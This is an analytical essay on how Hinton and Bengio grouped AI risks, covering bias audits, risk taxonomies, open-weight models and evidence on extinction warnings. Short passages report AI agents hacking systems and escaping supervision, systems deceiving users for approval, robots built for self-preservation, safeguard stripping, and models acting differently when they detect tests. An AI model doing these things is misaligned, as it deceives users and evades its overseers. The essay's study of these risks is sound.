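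The oldest model that Gao and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points, more than the human employers did. Of the thirteen later models, four showed no clear gap and nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those nine results lose significance after a correction for the number of models. Ten of the twelve later models with results for gender favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that companies' efforts to train models in acceptable behaviour first overshot and then came closer to neutral. They didn't test that explanation, and they had only one model from 2023.

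These results support Hinton's claim that progress is possible. If a gap in either direction counts as bias, only one of the nine models that favoured Black names, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, had a larger gap than the human employers. But the comparison with people is rough. In an older field experiment, employers called back about 6.5 per cent of applicants with Black-sounding names, so a gap of roughly 3.2 points gave White names a 50 per cent advantage. The same gap gives a much smaller relative advantage when a model accepts half of all applicants.

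Other researchers have found that whether a model appears biased can depend on how it is questioned. Bai and colleagues reported in 2025 that side-by-side comparisons reveal associations that largely don't appear when a model makes single judgements. Lukk reported in 2026 that models handing out charitable aid favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them together. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, asking for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four applicants.

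Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant gap after correction. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by about a tenth of a place, at least as large an effect as any demographic one they measured. For rankings, they could rule out a penalty as large as Lukk's only in hiring, because their tests in lending and triage were not sensitive enough. They also averaged results across the five models, which could hide a gap of one percentage point in a single model. They relied on disguised comparisons for their rankings because models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and these five usually recognised an undisguised one.

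An employer's wording can also affect bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that models favoured non-White candidates when a job advertisement used inclusive language and disadvantaged them when it used the coded language of "cultural fit". These results don't contradict the other two audits, which signalled race only through names, because this study gave the models an explicit racial label. Even if engineers freeze a model's weights, each employer writes a new advertisement, so finding no bias with one advertisement is little evidence that there will be none with the next.

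In the Geneva interview, Thompson had asked Hinton about a harder case, a medical system trained on US patient records that gives bad advice to someone from Zambia. Hinton answered with his example about mortgages. To find the problem Thompson described, testers would need reliable records from Zambian patients as well as frozen weights, and the lack of those records is probably why the system performs badly.

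### Why "less biased" is not one scale

Hinton's target depends on people agreeing which of two systems is less biased. His parole example shows why they may not. Suppose a parole board considers 1,000 prisoners from each of two groups, and 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B would reoffend if released (the groups' base rates). A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, flags the prisoners it predicts will reoffend, and the board refuses them parole.

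Suppose also that, in each group, the classifier flags 80 per cent of the prisoners who would reoffend, and that its precision, the share of flagged prisoners who would reoffend, is also 80 per cent.

- In group A, 500 prisoners would reoffend and the classifier flags 400 of them. Those 400 are 80 per cent of all its flags, so it flags 500 prisoners, 100 of them wrongly. The other half of the group is harmless, so its false positive rate is 100 out of 500, or 20 per cent.
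- In group B, 200 would reoffend and the classifier flags 160 of them. It flags 200 prisoners in all, 40 of them wrongly. Its false positive rate is 40 out of 800, or 5 per cent.

A harmless prisoner in group A is therefore four times as likely to stay in prison as one in group B. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *r* the share of reoffenders the classifier finds and *v* its precision:

False positive rate = *r* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*

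If *r* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier produces no false positives. Its designers could bring both rates to 20 per cent by flagging another 120 harmless prisoners in group B, but then only half the flags in that group would be correct, compared with 80 per cent in group A.

Hinton asks only for an improvement on the old system, so suppose that the classifier replaces a human board with the record below.

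| Measure | Board, group A | Board, group B | Classifier, group A | Classifier, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders refused parole | 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Refusals that were correct | 74% | 47% | 80% | 80% |
| Harmless prisoners refused parole | 25% | 20% | 20% | 5% |

The classifier is less biased by one measure and more biased by another. It closes a 27-point gap in how often a refusal is correct, but it widens the gap in how harmless prisoners are treated from 5 points to 15. Even so, harmless prisoners in both groups have a better chance of release than before. Hinton could reasonably prefer the classifier, and a prisoner in group A could reasonably object that most of the improvement went to group B. Gao and colleagues cite a similar case in lending, where Fuster and colleagues found that machine learning predicted credit risk more accurately but widened the disparities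 between racial groups.

A real parole board would struggle to get even these figures. It never learns whether the prisoners it kept inside would have reoffended, and its records of reoffending depend on whom the police arrest. Rolling Stone India reports, for example, that the crime-prediction program PredPol targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods far more than white ones. If the police look harder for crime in one group, that group's recorded base rate will be too high, and testing a frozen model against the same records won't reveal the error.

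### From measurement to repair

Gebru had done the kind of measuring that Hinton recommends. With Joy Buolamwini, she found that facial-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time, against 0.8 per cent for white men. Hinton's optimism about measuring bias thus rests partly on methods that Gebru, whose concerns he ranked below his own, helped to develop.

Someone with authority over a system still has to act on what the testers find. Chowdhury's team at Twitter found that the company's image-cropping software focused more on the faces of white women than on those of people of colour. After Elon Musk took over Twitter in 2022, the company eliminated the team. Google had already parted with Gebru and Mitchell. Bias may be easy to fix technically, but these cases suggest that companies don't reliably keep the people who look for it.

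Hinton told Tapper that the United States and China might agree on preventing an AI takeover, because "we're all in the same boat", but that agreement on election manipulation or robot warfare would be much harder. Discrimination resembles the harder cases. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says in Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* that the harms of present AI systems "are really not evenly distributed". A bank that buys a biased lending program is not harmed by the bias, so it has less reason to pay to fix the program than if it threatened everyone.

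Some of the harms that worry ethics researchers also have little to do with biased scores. Seeta Peña Gangadharan, a professor at the London School of Economics, studies people whom automated systems lock out of services. A member of her team interviewed an older Black woman in Los Angeles who could not get housing because of her score on a "vulnerability index". The woman appealed several times without success, and got a review only after she cornered a city official at a public event. A fairer index might have scored her differently, but it would not have given her anyone to appeal to. Hinton's remedy also requires a biased decision-maker that a better system can replace. There is none in the case of the sexual images that Mitchell mentioned, or of the Kenyan workers who took home as little as $1.32 an hour for screening traumatic material to train ChatGPT.

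### The comparison with human decisions

Hinton's best reply is that people make biased decisions too. If a company rejects a hiring model because it is slightly biased, the applications go back to managers, who may be more biased. In the Geneva interview, he compared this to self-driving cars that kill half as many people as ordinary cars. He thought it would be rational to accept such cars but that the public would insist on almost no deaths, and he expected the same difficulty with bias.

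This reply is strong where a model replaces human decision-makers and someone has tested both on comparable cases. But employers seldom know how biased their own managers are, so a company can easily claim an improvement that nobody has measured. Comparing a system's bias with a manager's also leaves out how many people the system judges. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The claims are still unproven, but Gao and colleagues say virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's software. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can try another employer. But if biased software rejects an applicant and the next employer uses it with the same settings, the applicant may face the same bias again, even if the software is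 fairer on average than the managers it replaced.

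## Whether the lists blurred problems with different causes and remedies

Bias needs its own remedy, and critics can say the same of nearly every other risk that Hinton and Bengio named. Their objection to the joint lists has three parts:

- The risks differ in their causes, in the evidence for them and in what would reduce them.
- A speaker who puts them all in one list hides those differences.
- Listeners may therefore believe in the doubtful risks because they believe in the well-documented ones, or expect one remedy to work for all of them.

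Nobody seriously disputes that the risks differ. Whether a list hides their differences depends on what else the speaker says about the risks. An experiment could test what listeners conclude by telling one of two audiences about phishing, then giving both the same warning about takeover.

Loose vocabulary makes the differences between AI harms harder to see. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticises the debate for running distinct scenarios together, and notes that Bengio's article of September 2023 appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Bengio sorted harms by cause in that article but blurred their severity. Critics of existential-risk talk also blur distinctions. In her book *Unmasking AI*, Joy Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating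 them.

Listeners can sometimes reasonably count evidence for one risk as evidence for another. Suppose a listener gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will soon be capable of serious damage. If AI is that capable, she gives a wave of cyberattacks an 80 per cent chance and a takeover 10 per cent. If it isn't, she gives the attacks 20 per cent and takeover zero. Her overall estimate for takeover is therefore 5 per cent. If the attacks then happen, she should raise her estimate for that capability to 80 per cent and her estimate for takeover to 8 per cent (assuming the attacks are relevant to takeover only because they show capability). The attacks are a good reason to worry somewhat more about takeover, but not to consider it as well established as the attacks themselves, which is the mistake critics fear a list encourages.

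### How far the evidence differs

Surveillance is among the best-documented risks on Hinton's lists. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites a phone-hacking campaign in Greece against opposition politicians, and Poland's use of Pegasus spyware against civil society groups. These cases show that democracies spy on their critics, but they don't show how much the spying depended on AI.

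Hinton gave no example to support his claim in Stockholm that fake videos were already corrupting elections. To show that a fake video corrupted an election, researchers would have to find out whether it changed votes or kept people from voting, which is harder than showing that the video exists.

In 2016 Hinton predicted that AI would interpret most medical images within about five years, with radiologists only checking the results. In July 2025 he told Thompson, in a second Geneva interview, that he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is (transcript in Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025). Thompson mentioned data showing that AI had helped the lowest-paid call centre workers most. Hinton expected call centres to end up with very few people, who would supervise AI systems. The data and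 Hinton's forecast could both be right, since a tool can help workers for some years before it replaces them.

The evidence on biological weapons consists mostly of laboratory work and forecasts. Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 study in which a drug company's researchers examined whether AI could help create toxic compounds like the nerve agent VX. VX is a chemical weapon rather than a virus, and designing a compound is easier than making and spreading it. In November 2026 the AI expert Stuart Russell forecast that open-weight models that don't exist yet might within a year pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports that he expected users to strip out the safeguards and create biological weapons.

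In the 2025 interview, Hinton discussed takeover and put the chance of a catastrophe for humanity at about 20 per cent over 20 years, but said that such numbers were "all just gut feelings". The evidence on how AI agents behave has improved since then. Ma reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed new hacks by its agents, some of which took place after the company had added safeguards in response to the July attack on Hugging Face. None of these agents took over anything, but the hacks make escape from human supervision better documented than several of the supposedly nearer harms. The evidence therefore does not steadily weaken as a list moves from present harms to future ones.

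### Sorting the risks by who is accountable

Andrew Critch, a safety researcher, and Stuart Russell proposed a different way of dividing the risks. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, ask whose actions lead to a harm, whether those people act as one, and whether they do it deliberately. The answers give six types:

1. Diffusion of responsibility: many parties contribute and no single institution is mainly responsible.
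2. Bigger than expected: a technology affects far more people than its makers planned for.
3. Worse than expected: makers hope for a large benefit and cause a large harm.
4. Wilful indifference: makers carry on because they do not care enough about the harm.
5. Criminal weaponisation.
6. State weaponisation.

They designed the scheme to cover every possible case, but they point out that this alone proves little. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. A classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests ways to prevent them. By that standard, Hinton's division between misuse and takeover works poorly for four of the risks he discussed.

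**Job loss** has no malicious user, although Hinton at first filed it under misuse. A law against malicious users would not prevent it.

In Critch and Russell's scheme, job loss fits best under diffusion of responsibility. Hinton's remark that companies could replace most workers without thinking about what happens next sounds more like wilful indifference, but one thoughtful employer could do little to prevent widespread job loss. In Critch and Russell's Production Web story, companies that insist on human workers fall behind because they can't match their automated competitors' prices.

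The story also connects job loss with loss of control. Managers adopt software that gradually takes over their jobs, and one version learns to improve the software. Within a few years, machines can do almost any job. At first most people benefit from cheap goods and generous severance pay. Then automated companies in construction, freight, manufacturing and other industries begin trading mostly with each other, until they need nothing from anyone else. They pursue profit and market share, as the executives they learned from did, and gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time people agree this is dangerous, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them.

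Critch and Russell offer this as fiction, and its least plausible part is that governments fail to act for years while the damage grows. But it contains no criminal and no single system that seizes power, so it fits neither half of Hinton's division well. They also give a small real example of the same type, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage.

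At Collision in 2023, Hinton acknowledged that echo chambers existed before large language models and blamed them on companies competing for clicks. According to Engadget's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton isn't convinced good AI will triumph over bad* (2023), he thought a language model might even end them, but considered changes in company policy particularly important.

In two of Critch and Russell's stories, the type of risk depends on what the company knows. In one, an email assistant learns from how often people send the messages it suggests. People send more of these messages when they are nervous about offending someone, so the assistant learns to make them nervous. Its makers didn't want this and didn't notice it for years, so the harm is classed as worse than expected. In the other story, a company learns from automated tests that it gains users when existing users create problems for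 each other that only its products can solve. Employees complain, but there is never a convenient time to change a profitable strategy, so this harm is classed as wilful indifference.

The makers in the first story need better measurements, such as asking people how they feel about their email as well as counting what they send. The company in the second needs outside pressure, because it already has the complaints and ignores them. An echo chamber could begin as the first kind of harm and become the second. In both cases, a system is maximising something easy to count instead of what people want, which is also how safety researchers expect a more powerful system to go wrong. Echo chambers therefore share a technical fault with loss of control, but Hinton does not mention that fault in his list.

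**Autonomous weapons** are a choice armed forces are making now, and Critch and Russell would put them under state weaponisation. Engadget reports Hinton's worry that companies and armies might "love" wars in which the casualties are replaceable machines. But he also connected these weapons with AI takeover. In the 2025 interview he said it was obvious that battle robots would have self-preservation built in. Such a robot would not have to infer that survival is useful.

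A treaty against such weapons could therefore reduce both risks. But research that made weapons perfectly obedient would not stop a general from ordering a massacre. A treaty also would not stop a system that gained power by persuading people, which Hinton considered a likely route.

People can spread disinformation deliberately, and Critch and Russell's scheme classes this as harm by criminals or states. But AI can also mislead people without anyone intending it. Russell pointed out in his November 2026 interview that developers train chatbots to please users, so they may give people the answers they want to hear, even if they are false. Critch and Russell had described a more serious version, in which a system that learns only from users' approval gets more of it by deceiving them. Hinton told Thompson that language models were already very good at persuading people to do things. A propagandist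 or a deceptive AI system could use that ability, so evidence of it is relevant to both dangers, but a law that punishes propagandists would address only the first.

### The remedies Hinton named

Hinton told Thompson in 2025 that, apart from the existential threat, "each threat has a different specific fix for it". His example was engineered viruses. He said companies that make biological material from a sequence sent over the internet should have to check that it isn't dangerous, and he complained that they were not yet doing so. He had named most of the other remedies at Collision two years earlier.

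| Risk | Type in Critch and Russell's scheme | Remedy Hinton named |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Diffusion of responsibility | Redistribution, which he called "socialism" |
| Echo chambers | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference | Changes in company policy |
| Autonomous weapons | State weaponisation | A treaty like the Geneva Conventions |
| Disinformation | Mostly criminal or state weaponisation | Labels, and penalties like those for counterfeit money |
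| Engineered viruses | Mostly criminal weaponisation | Checks by companies that make biological material |
| Takeover | Several types | Research on control |

The scheme sorts risks by how they come about, so takeover, which is an outcome, doesn't belong to any single type. A takeover could follow from a design that went worse than its makers expected, from a terrorist's instructions or from competition among companies. Hinton's lists mix causes with outcomes, and the critics have a point here, because someone who hears "autonomous weapons" and "takeover" as separate risks may miss that the first could lead to the second.

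Hinton doubted several of his own remedies. In Stockholm he said that it was "not clear what to do" about job loss. CTV News reports that he did not see how anyone could stop defence departments from building battle robots. By then, countries had discussed such robots for ten years under a United Nations weapons convention without agreeing on a law. He was also unsure whether fake news could be treated like counterfeit money, where governments punish people who knowingly use or keep false banknotes. A similar law could punish someone who knowingly publishes a fake video, but not the many people who believe it and pass it on. Nor would it apply when a chatbot misleads people without anyone intending it.

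These answers largely rebut the charge that Hinton himself confused the problems, but they are a weaker defence of his shorter speeches. At the Nobel banquet he asked for forceful action on the short-term risks without explaining that viruses and echo chambers need quite different measures. A guest who knew nothing else about his views could easily have left with the impression the critics describe.

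By 2026 Hinton was asking for institutions that would deal with several risks at once. In September he called for independent evaluators to test AI models, and said that senators had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which checks that medicines are safe. According to Ma, he wanted regulation to work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that in October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

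Testers could find out whether a model helps people design viruses, writes convincing propaganda or tries to escape. Job loss would be harder to test for, because a model that does an accountant's work perfectly would pass, and the harm depends on what thousands of employers then do. Critch and Russell also want governments to regulate algorithms somewhat as they regulate food and drugs, but they add that nobody can prevent such combined effects by auditing one company at a time. Some institution would have to watch how AI systems interact across the economy.

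### Smaller harms that add up

Kasirzadeh gives a reason to consider the risks together despite their different causes. She calls the usual scenario, in which a superintelligence suddenly destroys or permanently cripples humanity, *decisive* existential risk. In what she calls *accumulative* existential risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She cites Hinton's CNN remark about Gebru as an example of treating social and existential risks as separate.

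Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and people can no longer tell real recordings from fake ones. Governments watch everyone, and criminals break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. After years of fabricated news, they distrust the authorities trying to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

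The case for treating these harms together depends on whether their effects multiply or simply add up. Suppose a healthy society has a 1 per cent chance of never recovering from a given attack, and five harms have weakened it. If each harm adds one percentage point, the chance is 6 per cent, and removing one harm reduces it to 5. If each harm doubles the chance, it is 32 per cent, and removing one reduces it to 16. In the second case, a government that restored trust in the news would also greatly reduce the risk of collapse. Kasirzadeh believes that harms reinforce each other, but she presents no measurements and calls for computer simulations to test the idea.

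Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and that Covid-19 quickly turned from a regional problem into a global one. The pandemic supports her point about how far a crisis can spread, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. She answers that a complicated theory is more realistic and that researchers should look for early warning signs. She leaves open how anyone would identify the threshold beyond which society cannot recover, and until someone does, the theory will be hard to disprove.

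The accumulative account fits Hinton's lists well, since its scenario includes job loss, fake videos, surveillance, cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and discrimination. But it does not include a takeover, so it connects these risks with each other and with the end of civilisation without explaining why they belong with a superintelligence that seizes control. An earlier paper, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), comes closer to explaining this. It argues that the harm done by today's AI, besides affecting people now, could make other existential risks worse. A country whose citizens no longer agree on basic facts might, for example, be slow to agree on shutting down a dangerous system. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe their work as a first step and do not estimate how large such effects would be.

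Even if Kasirzadeh is right, one remedy would not be enough. For decisive risks, she recommends central control, with international monitoring of advanced AI and emergency plans, somewhat like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends many separate bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system.

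### Where the remedies conflict

Different remedies are hardest to manage when reducing one risk increases another, because governments then can't adopt them all. The dispute over open-weight models is the clearest example.

Hinton saw these models mainly as a source of misuse. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he called releasing their weights "crazy" without mentioning any benefits. Bengio agreed about the danger. In his April 2025 talk, he said it was impossible to keep bad actors from using such models, since they can delete the lines of code that contain safety checks or train the model further until its safeguards disappear. But he called the matter "not a black and white thing", because open weights also speed up safety research, including his own group's, and spread power that a few companies would otherwise hold.

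The difference may be related to how each man sorted the risks. Hinton's two kinds of risk in Stockholm were misuse and takeover, and restricting open weights seems to reduce both. Bengio's groups included concentrated power, so he also had to consider that the restriction could increase that risk. This is a good argument for careful sorting, since leaving a risk off the list makes it easy to miss that a remedy may increase it. Hinton's sorting does not prove how he reasoned, though, because he was answering a broad question about risks and mentioned open weights only briefly.

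Considerable power is at stake, since three providers account for about 88 per cent of US companies' use of AI through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). The article's author works for Reflection, an AI company, and argues for open models, so his conclusions deserve more caution than the figure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which also favours openness, gives examples of people who depend on it. Farmers in East Africa use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without a signal, and a broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market.

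These users do not need the most powerful models, which suggests a compromise. CFG, a European think tank, proposes stricter conditions for more advanced models, so that in future only verified users could get the weights of some of them. The farmers could keep their cassava model, while a terrorist could not download one that designs viruses. This removes much of the conflict, but not the part that worried Bengio, because economic and military power will come from the most advanced systems, which the proposal would restrict.

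Restrictions would also have to work quickly and in more than one country. Mozilla puts the average gap between the best closed and open models at about four months, and reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that China has embraced open-weight models, so an American ban would leave many of them available. Russell suggested building an unremovable security lock into computer chips, because software cannot be recalled once people have copied it. Such a lock could work against misuse wherever the chips are sold, but it could also give whoever controls it a say over what everyone else may run, the kind of power that open weights are supposed to spread.

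Bengio said in the same talk that it was "really difficult to navigate all these risks". He wanted states and international organisations to manage advanced AI together as a global public good, so that neither the market nor a single country would decide who gets it. This would address both misuse and concentrated power if the countries involved could agree and did not abuse the arrangement themselves.

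Hinton's own hopes involve a similar conflict between preventing misuse and preventing loss of control. In 2023 he said he was not convinced that good AI would win against bad AI. Two years later he wanted researchers to make sure the most powerful systems were benevolent, so that these systems could control the malevolent ones that bad actors would train, "because we won't be able to". People would then rely on AI systems they could not overrule, and if the training had failed, the systems meant to defend against misuse would themselves take over.

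## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms

Even remedies that don't conflict compete for the time and money of the same lawmakers, donors and researchers. The *distraction argument* holds that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from near-term harms. Before Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, experts in the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues. Nature's editors took up the argument in June 2023, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes their conclusion that "[f]earmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Whittaker, who had criticised Hinton's ranking of the risks a month earlier, also complained that a "ghost story" was hijacking attention.

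Hinton and Bengio could reply that their lists ask people to attend to present harms as well. Blake Richards and three other researchers answered this argument in Noema Magazine in July 2023, writing that attention is finite and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a society tends to concentrate on a few subjects. They were objecting to making extinction risk a "global priority", a phrase from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published that May. Hinton and Bengio both signed the statement, which, unlike their lectures, mentions no present harm from AI.

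The distraction argument is that warnings of extinction cause present harms to receive less public concern, less money and research, or less attention from legislators than they otherwise would. It could be right about one of these and wrong about the others. To prove any version, a critic has to show that the warnings changed something and that the change left less for present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* tests the usual claims this way and finds them largely unsupported. For example, investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than warnings of extinction do. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

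### What headlines did to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such warnings affect public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read only about immediate dangers, a third read only about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

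Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate risks. The last column gives p-values corrected for testing many hypotheses. Values below 0.05 are usually considered statistically significant.

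| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

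Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is significant. If distraction were strong, most of them should be negative. The one negative estimate, a fall of 0.42 points in rated impact, narrowly misses significance. It did not recur in the third experiment, where the published figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But Hoes and Gilardi do not explain why the two estimates are half a point apart. The method may be the reason, since each participant rated one immediate risk in the second experiment and all of them in the third.

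Even people who had just read about existential threats thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange if they were asked about the end of humanity, and it suggests that the impact scale did not measure severity well.

A rating scale also lets people rate every risk as serious, while the distraction argument is about people who have to choose among risks. The first two experiments did ask participants to rank outcomes, but the main article does not give those results. Five headlines in one survey are also far less exposure than years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made the suitably modest claim that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the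 expense" of present ones.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* relies on an analysis of Google data from 2022 and 2023, in which searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" all rose after the warnings of spring 2023. After adjusting for general interest in AI, the analysis estimated that a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of usual variation) in interest in existential risk was accompanied by a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in interest in copyright and a rise of 0.3 in interest in Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates assume that no other event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news.

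### Which messages move people to act

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to choose among 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each question showed four messages at random, and respondents picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Each respondent answered 15 questions and saw every message about three times on average.

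Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six.

These scores are relative, and there was no control group that saw no message, so existential risk could come last and still affect many people. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. A single line about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real sharply lowered the average for mental health, and a badly written line about extinction could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way.

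Trippenbach and colleagues work on public campaigns. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at CFG, the think tank that proposed graded access to open-weight models. They take the danger of extinction seriously and want the public to demand regulation, so they had no obvious reason to make warnings about extinction look unpersuasive. But an earlier survey of theirs had already led them to pick jobs and children as promising themes, and they wrote the messages that confirmed this choice.

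Extinction also ranked last in a larger British trial in March 2026. The research group Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports index scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job loss, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for human extinction. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. Jobs may have ranked first in the American test partly because the environment was not among its themes. Social Change Lab also intended its research for campaigns, and its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised results that AI safety campaigners could use immediately.

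People don't necessarily worry more about a harm because it is near in time. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told some Americans that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, and told others that it would happen by 2030 or 2060. Those who read the early date were not significantly more alarmed, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. A date attached to a general forecast may alarm people much less than a harm they can picture happening to their own family or town.

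These results make it unlikely that warnings of extinction distract the public from present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the pause letter and the May 2023 statement. But the warnings can still take up the time of editors, donors and ministers, even if most people have little interest in the subject.

### Mixed warnings and famous messengers

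Hinton and Bengio warned their audiences about job loss and extinction together. The closest test of such a joint warning is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In July and August 2026, the research firm played scripts to focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to record their reactions. The scripts began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then covered emerging problems, catastrophic misuse and AI that threatens humanity on its own. They ended with six proposed policies.

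Engagious had expected present concerns to make the later warnings of catastrophe more credible. In July they were not enough to persuade conservatives, although liberals were largely persuaded. The July script supported the warnings by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. For the August groups, Engagious replaced these citations with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of, and participants found catastrophic risk much more plausible. In July, participants had supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

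Other parts of the script also changed between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole result. In its summary, Engagious does not report how many people took part or whether hearing about catastrophe made anyone care less about jobs or privacy. Company heads are also different messengers from Hinton, who had given up his post, or Bengio, a university professor.

A lecture can change minds about extinction. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes and then discussed objections with Kestin. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies continued largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.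 Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

This audience had chosen to come and was already very worried. The survey had no comparison group and no questions about bias or jobs, and the speaker helped to run it. Raising people's estimate of risk also may not raise their support for action. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a study of 1,200 Americans, found that fearful messages raised perceived risk the most, but hopeful messages raised support for regulation more.

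None of these studies gave people a mixed list from a scientist as famous as Hinton and then measured their concern about present harms.

### Money and research effort

Survey respondents can worry about both extinction and present harms, but money a foundation spends on one is not available for the other. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites more than $600 million that went to the Future of Life Institute for work on existential risk. This is a huge sum for the field, but it supports the distraction argument only if the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

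The analysis of Google searches also covered two large funders of AI ethics, the Ford and MacArthur foundations. The table divides each grant by the number of years it covers.

| Funder | Recipient | Grant made in 2021, per year | Grant made in 2023, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | $0.11 million | $0.44 million |
| Ford | DAIR | $0.33 million | $0.55 million |
| MacArthur | Algorithmic Justice League | – | $0.25 million |
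| MacArthur | AI for the People | $0.10 million | $0.18 million |
| MacArthur | DAIR | $0.50 million | – |

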